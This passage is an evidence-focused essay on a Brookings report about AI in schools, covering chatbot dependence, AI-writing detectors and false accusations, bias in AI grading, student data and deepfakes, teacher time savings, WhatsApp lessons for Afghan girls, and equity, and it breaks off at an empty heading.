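The study most relevant to schools suggests that unhappiness comes before dependence on AI. Nagata and colleagues describe research that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. The adolescents used AI to escape their feelings and to find connection. A teacher who sees a withdrawn pupil talking to a chatbot may therefore be seeing a symptom of distress. The chatbot could still make the distress worse in some cases, or keep the pupil from finding better help, but one study isn't enough to establish whether it does.

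### Relief and practice

Some people feel better after talking to a chatbot. Brookings describes a Stanford study of young adults who used Replika, in which many felt supported and 3% credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. The participants were also lonelier than most, and the study had no comparison group to show how they would have felt without Replika. Such reports justify further research, but they don't show that a companion chatbot is a safe substitute for help in a crisis.

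AI can also give teenagers a private place to practise social skills. In the Common Sense survey, 18% used AI companions for conversation or social practice. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, cites earlier research showing that companions can make it easier to disclose a problem, explore one's identity and rehearse difficult conversations. The Reddit discussions concern relationships with companions and possible overreliance, so they can't show how often practice helps or how often it becomes a habit of avoiding people.

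Practice is also hard to classify as narrow or wide use. The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2026) recommends keeping children's AI "task-bound" and avoiding open-ended, friend-like conversations. Rehearsing how to tell a friend that she has upset you is a specific task, but the AI has to play the friend to be useful. A good exercise might last ten minutes, include a friend who gets defensive, and end by encouraging the pupil to have the real conversation. An AI companion could offer the same rehearsal and then invite the pupil to keep talking about something else.

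Even if AI relieves loneliness, it may help isolated children less than those who already have friends. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed the same students three times. Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later, but it also predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. Students with more support from people in their lives got more of the benefit and less of the risk.

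If this holds for children, AI company would be least helpful to those who need company most. That would also weaken the case for giving chatbots to schools that can't afford counsellors, an idea McRae rejects. However, a lonely child may have nobody else to turn to, as can be the case for the isolated Afghan girls in the Brookings report. For such a child, a chatbot should be compared with no support, and students with several close friends are a poor guide to whether it would help.

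Very little of this research covers children. Nagata and colleagues found that work on generative AI and mental health has focused mostly on adults, and that most studies survey people only once. Long-term evidence is rare for adults too, according to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on AI companionship. Results from adults could understate the harm to a 12-year-old who has not yet learned to handle a quarrel, or overstate it for one who sees friends at school every day.

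Louis Tay, a psychologist at Purdue University, is leading a three-year study of unhealthy attachment to chatbots, particularly among teenagers. According to Axios, the team will build its own chatbots and track users' well-being and relationships over the long term. Building the chatbots should let the team vary how agreeable or human-like they are, which outside researchers can rarely do with commercial products.

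## Surveys and cases: trust, privacy and safety in schools

AI can also damage children's relationships with their teachers, even if the children never confide in a chatbot. Burns and colleagues rank damage to trust third among the risks, and Piedmont Exedra quotes their warning that trust may be one of AI's "greatest casualties".

### Doubt on both sides

In the Brookings interviews, 16% of teachers called the loss of trust between teachers and students "a significant concern". They worried mainly that students were handing in work that was not their own. Laird and colleagues report that in the CDT's national survey, which asked teachers about the issue directly, 71% agreed that students' use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether work was the student's own.

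Students have similar doubts about their teachers. According to AVID Open Access, those in the Brookings study generally accepted that teachers use AI to plan lessons, but they disliked AI feedback and grades, which made them feel that they weren't worth the teacher's time. Piedmont Exedra reports that students trust teachers less when teachers use AI to create lesson plans and assignments without being open about it. In the CDT survey, half of the students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher.

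Brookings considers trust necessary for students to benefit from AI. In its slides, it argues that AI's risks undermine the relationships and the ability to learn that students need to benefit from it. For example, even if a marking tool might save a teacher five hours a week and write accurate comments, a student may ignore them if she thinks the teacher never read her essay. The teacher also can't use the essay to decide what to teach next if he thinks a chatbot wrote it.

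This argument is persuasive for feedback and assessment but weaker for some other benefits. Software that reads a text aloud can help a dyslexic student whether or not she trusts her teacher, and an Afghan girl barred from school may not have a teacher. Brookings also did not test whether classes with less trust gain less from AI.

### How AI detectors work

Many teachers check suspicious work with a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. More than half of the teachers in the CDT survey had at least tried one.

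*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes three kinds of AI-writing detectors. The simplest use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, because AI tends to choose more predictable words than people do. The second kind also uses language models but makes more elaborate comparisons, such as between the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. The third kind is trained on large collections of human and AI writing to tell them apart.

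None of these methods produces evidence a teacher can check. A plagiarism checker can show the page a student copied, but a detector gives only a verdict and a probability, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. A student who is wrongly flagged therefore has no specific evidence to rebut.

Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available AI detectors on academic papers that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. The share that each detector wrongly labelled as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100%. The four simplest detectors flagged nearly every paper.

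The best commercial AI detectors do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested two of them on applications to an American master's programme from before ChatGPT's release. Each applicant had written about five essays of 250 to 500 words. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram for 0.3%.

Those low rates depend on using the detectors cautiously. For GPTZero, Isley and colleagues counted only essays labelled "AI written" with high confidence. When they also counted less confident verdicts and essays labelled "mixed", the share of essays wrongly flagged rose about tenfold. A teacher who treats "mixed" as proof of cheating will accuse many more honest students. The applicants were also adults writing polished essays, so the rates for a 13-year-old's homework could differ.

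### Second-language writers

The worry that AI detectors are unfair to second-language writers comes largely from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The detectors they tested wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders.

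Liang and colleagues also found a likely cause. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to use more predictable words, which made the detectors more likely to label their writing as AI-generated. When the researchers used ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of them. When they simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more. Some students could therefore have avoided a false accusation by using AI.

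Newer evidence on the leading detectors is more reassuring. Isley and colleagues found no sign that they wrongly flagged international applicants or people who had taken an English test more often than others, but there were so few errors that a modest difference would have been hard to detect. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, has reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, though a lot of homework is shorter than that.

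Other detectors still respond strongly to style. Park and colleagues compared the papers with versions that professional editors had corrected, so the author and content stayed the same. Editing raised one detector's rate of false flags from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. Whether second-language writers are more likely to be falsely flagged therefore depends on the detector and the length of the text.

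### How many honest students a school would accuse

The share of accusations that are false depends on how many students cheat as well as on the detector. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 80 AI essays and 9 honest ones:

share of flagged essays that are honest = 9 ÷ (9 + 80) ≈ 10%

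The table shows how this changes with other assumptions, if the detector still catches 80% of the AI essays:

| AI essays per 1,000 | Honest essays wrongly flagged | Students falsely accused | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 2 | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 9 | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 53% |

The 0.2% is roughly GPTZero's error rate per essay in the study by Isley and colleagues, if its errors were spread evenly. The third row shows why the share of essays written by AI matters. When AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, a detector with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags about 10 students and correctly flags 16 who cheated.

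The risk also grows over the year. With a 1% error rate, an honest student who writes ten essays has an almost 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one false flag. That would be about 86 of 900 honest students. If the errors depend on a student's style, fewer students would be accused, but some would be accused several times.

A teacher's suspicion is not a reliable safeguard. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. About a third of the essays the officers thought were more likely AI-written were human-written according to GPTZero. A teacher and a detector may also both be wrong for the same reason, such as an unusually formal style.

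KQED's *Teachers Are Using Software To See If Students Used AI* (2025) describes a student, Ostovitz, who now runs every homework assignment through several AI detectors before handing it in. This adds to her work, and each additional detector is another chance of a false alarm. If she changes her own sentences to get a lower score, she is writing for the software rather than the reader. John Grady, a teacher at Shaker Heights High School, runs all his students' essays through GPTZero but does not rely on it alone.

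A false accusation can seriously harm a student. William Quarterman had never used ChatGPT when his professor accused him of cheating with it, shortly before he was due to finish university. He told Tech & Learning, in *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI*, that he went back to his apartment and had what he now recognises as a panic attack. He had to prove that he had not cheated, and he felt he had no control over the outcome. He eventually cleared his name, but a 14-year-old may find it much harder to argue with a teacher.

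Such cases don't show how common false accusations are. In the CDT survey, fewer than one in five teachers knew of a student at their school who had been accused of cheating with AI wrongly or without proof, but teachers may never find out that an accusation was false. AccuTrain's *How AI Can Erode Student-Teacher Relationships and Trust* describes a 2024 study in which many students felt that AI had reduced their instructors' trust in them, even if they didn't rely on it.

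### Bias in AI feedback and grading

AI feedback can also be unfair. One Brookings slide includes a request for feedback on an essay by a seventh grader who listens to rap music, followed by the same request for a seventh grader who listens to classical music. The slide gives no results, but Winthrop has said that ChatGPT's feedback was more sophisticated for the classical music listener.

The example probably comes from work by Punya Mishra, the task force member, and his co-authors. In *GenAI is racist. Period*, Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024) gave five AI models two versions of a short essay about preparing to study, identical except that one mentioned rap and the other classical music. Each model marked each version 50 times.

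All five models gave the classical version a higher average score, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4 Turbo, at 1.7 points out of 100. Claude Opus showed the largest difference in feedback, with comments at a grade 9.2 reading level for the classical listener and 8.3 for the rap listener. The differences for the three ChatGPT models were 0.3 grades or less and not significant, and Gemini's comments had a higher reading level for the rap listener. A higher reading level means only longer words and sentences, which don't necessarily make feedback better.

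The test therefore shows that an irrelevant word can change some models' feedback, but not that ChatGPT is consistently biased. A few days later, Mishra conceded in *Racist or just biased?* (2024) that the team's original conclusion might partly reflect confirmation bias.

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) provides stronger evidence of bias. The Stanford researchers had four models comment on 600 eighth-grade essays, changing only the description of the student. When they said the student was an English language learner, the models commented more on spelling and grammar and less on evidence and argument. Words typical of that kind of feedback rose from about 4.9% to 8.7% of the words analysed. Students described as Black got more praise and less criticism than those described as white.

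More attention to grammar might suit a real English learner, but these essays contained the same mistakes whatever label the student was given. Tan and colleagues did not test whether students would learn less from the altered feedback. The models they used are now old. Few teachers would type a student's race into a prompt, and using only names associated with different groups had smaller and less consistent effects.

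However, a model may be able to infer a student's background without being told. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did not always guess from an essay whether the writer was a native English speaker, but when it did, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

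AI grading can be biased even in maths. In *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a researcher gave eight models the same maths work to grade, with details suggesting either a richer or a poorer family. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the richer version 10 points higher and GPT-4 Turbo 2 points higher, while the other six showed no significant gap. But five of those six gave full marks every time, although a third of the answers were wrong, so the lack of a gap doesn't show that they grade fairly.

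### Which software causes which harm

The Brookings safety heading covers several technologies, and banning chatbots would not remove all of the harms.

| Harm | Main source |
|---|---|
| Homework or feedback passed off as one's own | Generative AI |
| False accusations of cheating | Detectors, which schools adopted because of generative AI |
| Biased comments on essays | Generative AI, though human teachers can be biased too |
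| Sexualised deepfakes | Generative AI, often outside the school's control |
| Data breaches | Any system that stores student records |
| Monitoring, location tracking and facial recognition | Mostly other school software |

### Student data and breaches

Learning software records what students know, how they behave while using it and how much progress they make. Tan and colleagues write that some systems also use gender, pronouns or language background, and that companies have access to databases linking such details to test scores, attendance and disciplinary records. Chatbots also collect whatever students choose to tell them. A girl who asks for help with an essay about anxiety might mention her own panic attacks, which she would not report on a school form.

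Brookings warns of an "eternal digital footprint" and, according to Tech Brew, fears that a record of childhood difficulties could leave people "permanently branded". This is a prediction about what companies or thieves might do with the data, and the study did not observe such harm. Schools don't always choose to take the risk, since 24% of teachers in the CDT survey said that AI had appeared automatically in a tool they already used.

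In the same survey, 28% of teachers who used AI for many school purposes said their school had had a large-scale data breach in 2024–25, compared with 18% of those who used it for few or none. The groups had 226 and 259 teachers, so the gap is probably not due to chance, though the true difference could be from about 3 to 17 percentage points.

This doesn't show that AI caused the breaches. Schools that use a lot of AI may also use more software of every kind and give more companies access to student records. Teachers interested in technology may be more likely to hear about a breach. Overall, 23% of teachers reported one, the same share K-12 Dive gives for the year before, although schools' use of AI had grown.

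### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic but false image, video or recording of a person. In the CDT survey, 36% of students said that during 2024–25 they had heard of a deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 12% had heard of a sexual one made without the person's consent. These figures don't show how many people were victims, since many students can hear of the same deepfake.

Among students who said their school used AI for many purposes, 61% had heard of a deepfake, compared with 16% of those who reported few uses or none. A lesson planner or a maths tutor seems unlikely to cause this difference, since students can make deepfake images with other apps at home. The link may exist only because students who notice AI are more likely to report both its use at school and deepfakes. The same may be true of the survey's figures on AI romances.

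The sexual images are nonetheless one of the clearest harms of generative AI, because they can humiliate a child whether or not anyone believes they are real. Schools are poorly prepared to deal with them. Only 21% of teachers said their school or district had shared a policy on such images, and 10% said their training had covered whom to tell.

### Surveillance

Almost nine in ten teachers and students in the CDT survey said their school monitors what students do online, but only half of parents knew about it. Monitoring software can record searches, emails and what is on a student's screen. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, 29% said it covered students' personal devices and 39% said it continued outside school hours.

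Monitoring might alert an adult to a student who is thinking about self-harm. It can also get students into trouble, bring them to the attention of the police or reveal their sexual orientation without their consent. About a third of teachers said their school also tracks students' locations, a third said it uses facial recognition cameras, and a fifth said it analyses data to predict which students might commit a crime or an act of violence.

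Most of this monitoring predates generative AI. Every year since 2021–22, a school year that ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 88% or 89% of teachers have reported online monitoring. Some of the systems use other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, and would remain in place if a school banned chatbots.

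## Trials, surveys and cases: teachers' time, access and inequality

Some of the benefits Brookings lists do not require a child to talk to a chatbot. A teacher can use AI to write a worksheet, and a charity can use it to prepare lessons for children who have no school. These uses largely avoid the harm to children's thinking that interviewees described, because the children still do the schoolwork.

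### How much time AI saves teachers

According to Michigan Public, the Brookings report cites an American study in which teachers who use AI save nearly six hours a week, or about six weeks over a school year. Those figures match *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey by the polling company Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation.

Gallup surveyed 2,232 teachers in American public schools in March and April 2025. Teachers who used AI for a task at least monthly estimated, to the nearest half hour, how much time it saved or added each week. Gallup totalled the time saved across six tasks, including making worksheets, grading and administrative work, then subtracted any time added and trimmed the most extreme estimates. The average saving was 5.9 hours a week.

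That average covers only the 32% of teachers who used AI at least weekly. Across all teachers, the saving was 2.3 hours a week at schools with an AI policy and 1.7 at schools without one. To get six weeks a year, Gallup multiplied 5.9 hours by 37.4 weeks and divided by a contracted week of 37.5 hours. But teachers say they work about 50 hours a week, and dividing by that gives about 4.4 weeks.

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, and the Hg Foundation paid for a randomised trial of the same idea. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports that 259 science teachers in 68 schools took part for ten weeks in summer 2024. They taught Years 7 and 8 (pupils mostly aged 11 to 13). Half the schools, chosen at random, asked their teachers to prepare lessons with ChatGPT and gave them a guide to using it. Teachers in the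 other schools agreed to avoid generative AI. All the teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly diary.

In the last five weeks, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, and the others spent 81.5, a difference of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. A panel of science teachers who did not know how colleagues had made the materials found no difference in quality. However, Poet and Aston explain in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that the panel saw fewer examples than the researchers had hoped for, and that teachers chose which ones to send.

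### Why the survey and the trial differ

Gallup's figure is about 14 times as large as the trial's, but much of the gap arises because the two figures cover different work. The teachers in England recorded only their preparation for Year 7 and 8 science, which they taught for about five hours a week. If they saved time at the same rate across a 20-hour timetable, the total would be about 1.7 hours a week. Gallup also counted time saved on grading and paperwork, which the trial left out.

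The groups of teachers differ too. Gallup's weekly users had chosen to use AI, presumably because it suited their work, whereas very few of the English teachers had been using it to plan lessons. The trial's average also includes teachers who had ChatGPT but rarely used it.

The survey question was also much harder to answer. To say how much time AI saves, a teacher has to guess how long a worksheet would have taken without it. Small errors add up over several tasks. A teacher who saves 20 minutes on each of six tasks saves two hours, but will report three if she rounds each answer to the nearest half hour. In the trial, teachers only had to record how long they had spent, and data from the other schools showed how long the work took without AI.

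Diaries are still self-reports, and teachers knew which group they were in. A teacher who had agreed to test a time-saving tool might have recorded slightly less time than she spent.

A second English trial, with results published in October 2026, allows a comparison of both methods on one product, Aila. This is a free AI lesson planner from Oak National Academy, a public body that provides teaching materials. Booth reports in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant* that research with around 60 teachers, at the time of the 2024 launch, put the time saved at about three and a half hours a week, compared with 49 minutes in the trial.

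*AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*, the Education Endowment Foundation's announcement, describes an autumn 2025 trial with 464 teachers of children aged 7 to 11 in 108 schools. Teachers with the AI tool, Aila, spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, compared with three hours and 19 minutes for those without it. The comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the benefit of adding Aila to whatever teachers already had.

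| Evidence | Who and what it covers | Time saved per week |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup survey, 2025 | Weekly AI users in the US, six tasks | 5.9 hours |
| Oak's early research, 2024 | About 60 teachers, lesson planning with Aila | About 3.5 hours |
| ChatGPT trial, 2024 | Preparation for Year 7 and 8 science | 25 minutes |
| Aila trial, 2025 | All preparation for primary classes | 49 minutes |

Teachers in the Aila trial used the tool for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week, according to the foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, yet the saving in preparation time was 24%. If those lessons took as long to prepare as any others, cutting their preparation to nothing would have saved only 7%. Teachers may have kept Aila for lessons they had to plan from scratch, which take much longer than reusing last year's slides. The trial's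 rules may also have widened the gap between the two groups. Both agreed not to look for new resources on Oak's website, which could have made extra work for comparison teachers who normally relied on it.

The foundation rates the security of both results as high. Both show that AI saves some time without an obvious loss of quality, and that use declined over ten weeks. Surveys of British teachers in 2026 suggest that AI has a modest effect on the whole working week. Half of teachers said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had cut their hours, and one in ten said it had added to their workload (Kenney, 2026, *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*). Tes' *Teachers' use of AI soars* (2026) also reported that enthusiasm for AI was fading rapidly, even as more teachers used it.

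### Whether the saved time reaches students

Brookings expects teachers to devote saved time to students, and some do. Teachers told Gallup that they used it for more detailed feedback and more engaging lessons, but also to finish work during their contracted hours. In the ChatGPT trial, some teachers spent the time on other teaching tasks and others worked less.

Neither English trial measured what pupils learned. A primary teacher who saves 49 minutes a week could give each of 30 pupils about a minute and a half. If she spent the time on the five who are furthest behind, each would get almost ten minutes, which could matter a great deal over a year.

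Students could also gain if a lighter workload kept good teachers in the profession, which Brookings lists among the benefits. That is plausible, since almost all the teachers in the Aila trial described planning as a source of stress, but a ten-week trial can't show whether they will stay. However, the Education Endowment Foundation warns that some tools may encourage teachers to hand over all their planning, which could weaken their expertise. New teachers, who have the most to learn from planning lessons themselves, saved the most time with Aila.

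The foundation's next trial, of guidance on using Microsoft Copilot in English colleges, will run from February to May 2027. *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend on lesson planning* describes plans to observe lessons and hold discussions with learners at a few colleges, but this would still not measure students' learning.

### Lessons by WhatsApp for Afghan girls

The Brookings report's strongest example of AI widening access to education comes from Afghanistan, where the Taliban bar girls from school after sixth grade. In the passage NPR quotes, Burns and colleagues describe a programme that used AI to digitise the Afghan curriculum, create lessons from it and send them out by WhatsApp in Dari, Pashto and English. The description matches SOLAx, which the School of Leadership, Afghanistan (SOLA) launched in March 2024. SOLA ran a girls' boarding school in Kabul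 until 2021, when it fled to Rwanda.

A WhatsApp chatbot sends each lesson in small pieces, such as a short video, a recording or a document, followed by questions. Girls work at their own pace because many have electricity or a phone only once a day, once a week or less often, co-founder Shabana Basij-Rasikh says in KabulNow's *Online Learning Cannot Replace Classrooms for Afghan Girls, Shabana Basij-Rasikh Says* (2026). Many borrow a phone from a father or brother. They can delete the chat quickly and later use a PIN to resume where they stopped, according to ABC News' *After fleeing Afghanistan to continue educating girls, SOLA opens a permanent school in Rwanda* (2026).

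These precautions matter more than privacy settings do in most schools. Before leaving Kabul, Basij-Rasikh burned SOLA's records so that the Taliban could not learn which families had educated their daughters. SOLAx now keeps student records itself, so a data breach could put girls in danger.

Generative AI plays a smaller part in SOLAx than some summaries of the Brookings report imply. ProFuturo describes Afghan girls learning from "automated tutors", but co-founder Mati Amin said in Fast Forward's *Shabana Basij-Rasikh and Mati Amin Believe AI Can Help Restore the Right* (2025) that SOLAx was using AI to digitise and distribute the curriculum. A digital helper to support students individually was still planned, and he wanted Afghan educators to check the AI's output. Much of the benefit comes from putting lessons on an app that families already use. AI helps SOLAx produce those lessons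 faster, but a chatbot that sends prepared videos and questions doesn't need a large language model.

SOLAx had about 41,000 students by September 2026. About 85% of them, or roughly 35,000, live in Afghanistan. Even if all of these were girls shut out of secondary school, they would be only about 1.5% of the 2.4 million whom the United Nations counts as excluded. SOLAx had hoped to reach more than 500,000 students in its third year, which ends in March 2027.

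There is little evidence of how much girls learn through SOLAx. *Our worldwide impact*, a SOLAx page from when it had about 27,000 learners, reports over 190,000 hours of learning, 380,000 completed lessons and 2,100 certificates, but these figures don't measure what the girls learned. They average about seven hours and 14 lessons per learner, roughly what a secondary school provides in a day or two. Many girls probably signed up and stopped, while a smaller group studied for months.

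A planned trial could show how much Afghan girls can learn by phone, though it doesn't test SOLAx or AI. *Enhancing Resilience and Agency Through Remote Education For Afghan Girls*, from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty, describes a study of 3,200 girls. One group will get basic literacy and numeracy lessons by phone, another will get the same lessons and contact with other girls, and a third will get calls from teachers without lessons.

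### Why the right comparison is no schooling

A programme's effect depends on what would have happened without it, so the same lessons can be harmful in one country and valuable in another. Suppose a girl learns a fifth as much from WhatsApp lessons as she would in a classroom. The lessons are a clear gain if she has no school, because she would otherwise learn none of the material, but they would be a very poor substitute for a good school she could attend.

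Several of the Brookings risks are also less relevant in this comparison. A girl who has chosen to study in secret, with no marks to earn, has little reason to copy answers, and she has no teacher whose trust she could lose.

However, Bjelica (2026) reports in *Beyond the Ban*, for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, that some older girls do find other forms of education. Families who support their daughters' studies and have a smartphone may be the most likely to find them. SOLAx would add to those girls' other lessons, so its benefit could be smaller than if they had no other education.

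Basij-Rasikh rejects the idea that online lessons are good enough, and says they "should never excuse what is happening inside Afghanistan". SOLAx also would not justify a government closing a village school and giving its pupils a chatbot, because those pupils would otherwise have had a teacher. The case for AI is stronger where it provides teaching that pupils would not otherwise get, as in the Nigerian after-school programme, where De Simone and colleagues measured gains against having no extra lessons.

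### Dyslexia and other disabilities

A pupil with dyslexia may understand a history lesson but put so much effort into reading the textbook that she misses its point. Software can read the page aloud, and generative AI can also shorten the sentences, explain a word or turn her spoken answer into an organised paragraph. Software that reads text aloud existed long before ChatGPT, so only part of this benefit is new.

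Most of the evidence here is what people report or expect. A teacher told the Brookings researchers that neurodivergent children, who struggle with timing, pacing and structure, find it very helpful to have AI plan or organise their work, and like being able to ask as many questions as they want. In the Gallup survey, 57% of all teachers and 65% of special education teachers agreed that AI will make materials more accessible to students with disabilities. Agreement was 69% among teachers who had used AI and 41% among those who had not. This difference could reflect experience with AI or prior enthusiasm for it, and neither figure measures whether students learned more.

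Whether such help supports learning depends on the purpose of the task. Having AI read a history text aloud removes an obstacle to learning history, but in a reading lesson it could deprive the pupil of practice she needs. Help with structure is harder to judge, because a child who cannot start an essay without an outline may need one from AI, but may never learn to make her own if she always gets one.

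Trials of these tools also need a different design from those that take the chatbot away in the final exam. A blind pupil will use a screen reader all her life, so an exam without it would only measure her disability. A fair trial for dyslexic pupils might let them keep the reading software in a history exam and test their unaided reading separately. That would show whether the software had helped them learn history and whether it had held back their reading.

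### AI in assessment

Brookings groups the benefits of AI in assessment under automation, better and broader tests, and predictions that help teachers give support early. One teacher was "kind of blown away" by a platform that marked a pupil's exam and then highlighted what the pupil still needed to work on.

The second step is more useful for learning, because a pupil learns much less from a mark of 62 than from a list showing that she lost most of her points on fractions. But the list depends on accurate marking, and several models in the experiment on maths grading gave full marks to wrong answers. A pupil whose errors on fractions went unmarked would never be told to practise them.

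AI marking is easier to justify for practice work than for final exams, where a teacher should at least check it. A wrong suggestion for practice wastes perhaps half an hour and a teacher can correct it the next day, but a wrong exam grade can affect a pupil's choice of course or college. A wrong prediction that a pupil will fall behind can also do harm if it leads her teacher to expect less of her.

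American teachers still use AI much less for grading than for planning. Gallup found that 16% used it to grade or give feedback at least monthly, and 57% of those users thought it improved the quality of that work. In a related Gallup survey, 51% of school students thought teachers should be allowed to use AI for tasks such as planning lessons, but only 39% thought so for tasks such as grading.

### Income, place and language

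Burns and colleagues identify four divides that AI could deepen. The socioeconomic divide is between those who can and cannot pay for devices, connections and better tools. The geographic divide depends on electricity, internet coverage and the support a school can offer. Gallup found that 65% of American suburban teachers had used AI for work, compared with 58% in cities and 57% in towns and rural areas. In schools without science labs or computers, a phone may be the only way for pupils to use technology, so Brookings suggests an exception to school phone bans for lessons.

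The linguistic and cultural divide arises because language models learn from text, and much online text is in a few languages. In its slides, Brookings compares the twelve most spoken languages with the twelve most used online. A pupil who asks for help in a language with little online text may get a clumsier or less accurate answer, or one that uses examples from another country. Language can limit access even in a programme designed for local pupils, such as SOLAx, which teaches the later grades in English.

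### Paying for accuracy

The fourth is the accuracy divide. Winthrop told NPR that richer schools will be able to afford more advanced models, which are more accurate. She called this the "first time in ed-tech history" that schools would have to pay more for accuracy.

The historical claim is doubtful, because richer schools have long paid for new textbooks and subscriptions to reference works while poorer schools used old editions and free websites. A pupil can check the date in an old atlas, but the difference is now harder to see because a weak chatbot writes as fluently and confidently as a strong one.

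The prediction that accuracy will cost more is more plausible, but today's paid model can become free quite quickly. OpenAI first offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT in 2023, to paying subscribers. By the summer of 2024, pupils in Benin City were using it for free through Microsoft Copilot. Poorer schools may therefore stay behind richer ones but still get more accurate answers each year.

If a free model gets 5 in 100 school questions wrong and a paid one gets 2 wrong, a pupil who asks ten questions a day will get a wrong answer about every two days from the free model and every five days from the paid one. If the rates later fall to 2 and 1, the free model will still make twice as many errors as the paid one, but its users will get wrong answers no more often than paying users did before. The size of the gap on ordinary schoolwork matters more than which model is best at the hardest problems, but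 Winthrop gave NPR no error rates.

Open-weight models further weaken the link between price and accuracy. Their developers publish the trained model so that others can run it on their own computers, often without a licence fee. A single school might lack the equipment and staff to do this, but an education ministry could run one model for thousands of schools. Pupils would still need devices and a connection, and the model might work poorly in their language.

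Schools can also improve accuracy without buying a better model. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial, for example, worked from answers and notes that teachers had written. Preparing such material takes time and money, though many schools can share it. Richer schools will probably have an advantage, as Winthrop says, but it may come as much from vetted content and trained teachers as from a better model.

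### Whether AI narrows or widens gaps

The evidence so far weakly suggests that gaps widen among pupils who use the same AI tutor, since stronger pupils gained more in both Nigeria and Sierra Leone. A pupil who reads well and knows what she doesn't understand can ask a better question and use the answer better. In the Turkish trial, the gap narrowed only while pupils had a chatbot.

AI that supports teachers and tutors looks more promising for equality. Pupils of the lowest-rated tutors gained most from Tutor CoPilot, and Aila saved more time for teachers who were new or less confident in their subject knowledge. If poorer schools have more new teachers, these tools could help those schools most. But teachers who were confident with technology also saved more time, so schools that can't afford training could miss out.

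In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, almost none of it on equity. They think AI could narrow gaps if it gives pupils well-designed individual support and helps less experienced teachers, and if poorer districts have money for tools made for education. Brookings likewise recommends new forms of financing to close the divide.

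Richer pupils have more access to AI, but they do not always learn more as a result. They use it more often than disadvantaged students, yet their PISA reading scores have fallen much further since 2022. AI may not have caused the difference. If it did, unsupervised use would have narrowed the gap in scores by holding back the students with the most access, and giving other students the same chatbots would harm them too.

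## The argument that the risks outweigh the benefits

The Brookings verdict rests on an argument about what kind of harm AI does, not on how many harms participants mentioned. According to Brookings, the risks "differ in nature" from the benefits because they undermine children's "foundational development" and may prevent the benefits from being realised. Written out in full, the reasoning is roughly this:

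1. Children need certain abilities and trusting relationships to benefit from AI.
2. The way children use AI now weakens those abilities and relationships.
3. Present use can therefore keep children from getting the benefits.
4. Damage to abilities and relationships that children need for all their learning is worse than the loss of a benefit that depends on them.
5. The risks therefore overshadow the benefits for now, however many of each there are.

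Brookings does not state the fourth premise, but its conclusion that the risks outweigh the benefits depends on it. If AI's only harm were to cancel its own benefits, a child who used it would be no worse off than one who never had it.

The abilities include what Brookings calls core learning capacities, such as self-control, working memory and selective attention. Brookings also points out that young learners who lack foundational knowledge are especially likely to accept AI's mistakes as fact. A pupil who had a chatbot do her homework on the English Civil War will not notice when it later gets the order of events wrong, so even its good explanations are less useful to her. For relationships, the Brookings summary gives the example of trust between teachers and students, without which good AI materials lose much of their value.

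### Why counting comments cannot settle it

The argument is that the benefits depend on children's ability to learn, which the risks could damage. fitzyhistory puts it well by calling the benefits "additive" and the risks "foundational". Counting participants' comments could not establish this, because a count doesn't show whether one thing depends on another. The argument could be right even if nine comments in ten had praised AI, and the same proportion of complaints could concern only minor harms that leave children's ability to learn intact.

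fitzyhistory also goes further than the authors, claiming that AI cannot enhance a child's skills at all until the foundation is stable. Brookings writes only that the risks "may" prevent the benefits. The authors also say that the difference in nature is "largely" the reason for the verdict, which leaves room for harms of other kinds. A sexual deepfake hurts a child whether or not it affects her learning.

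The argument still depends on how large the harms and benefits are, even though it is not a calculation. For example, a child who lost 1% of her ability to concentrate but gained an excellent tutor would probably be better off.

### A model with invented numbers

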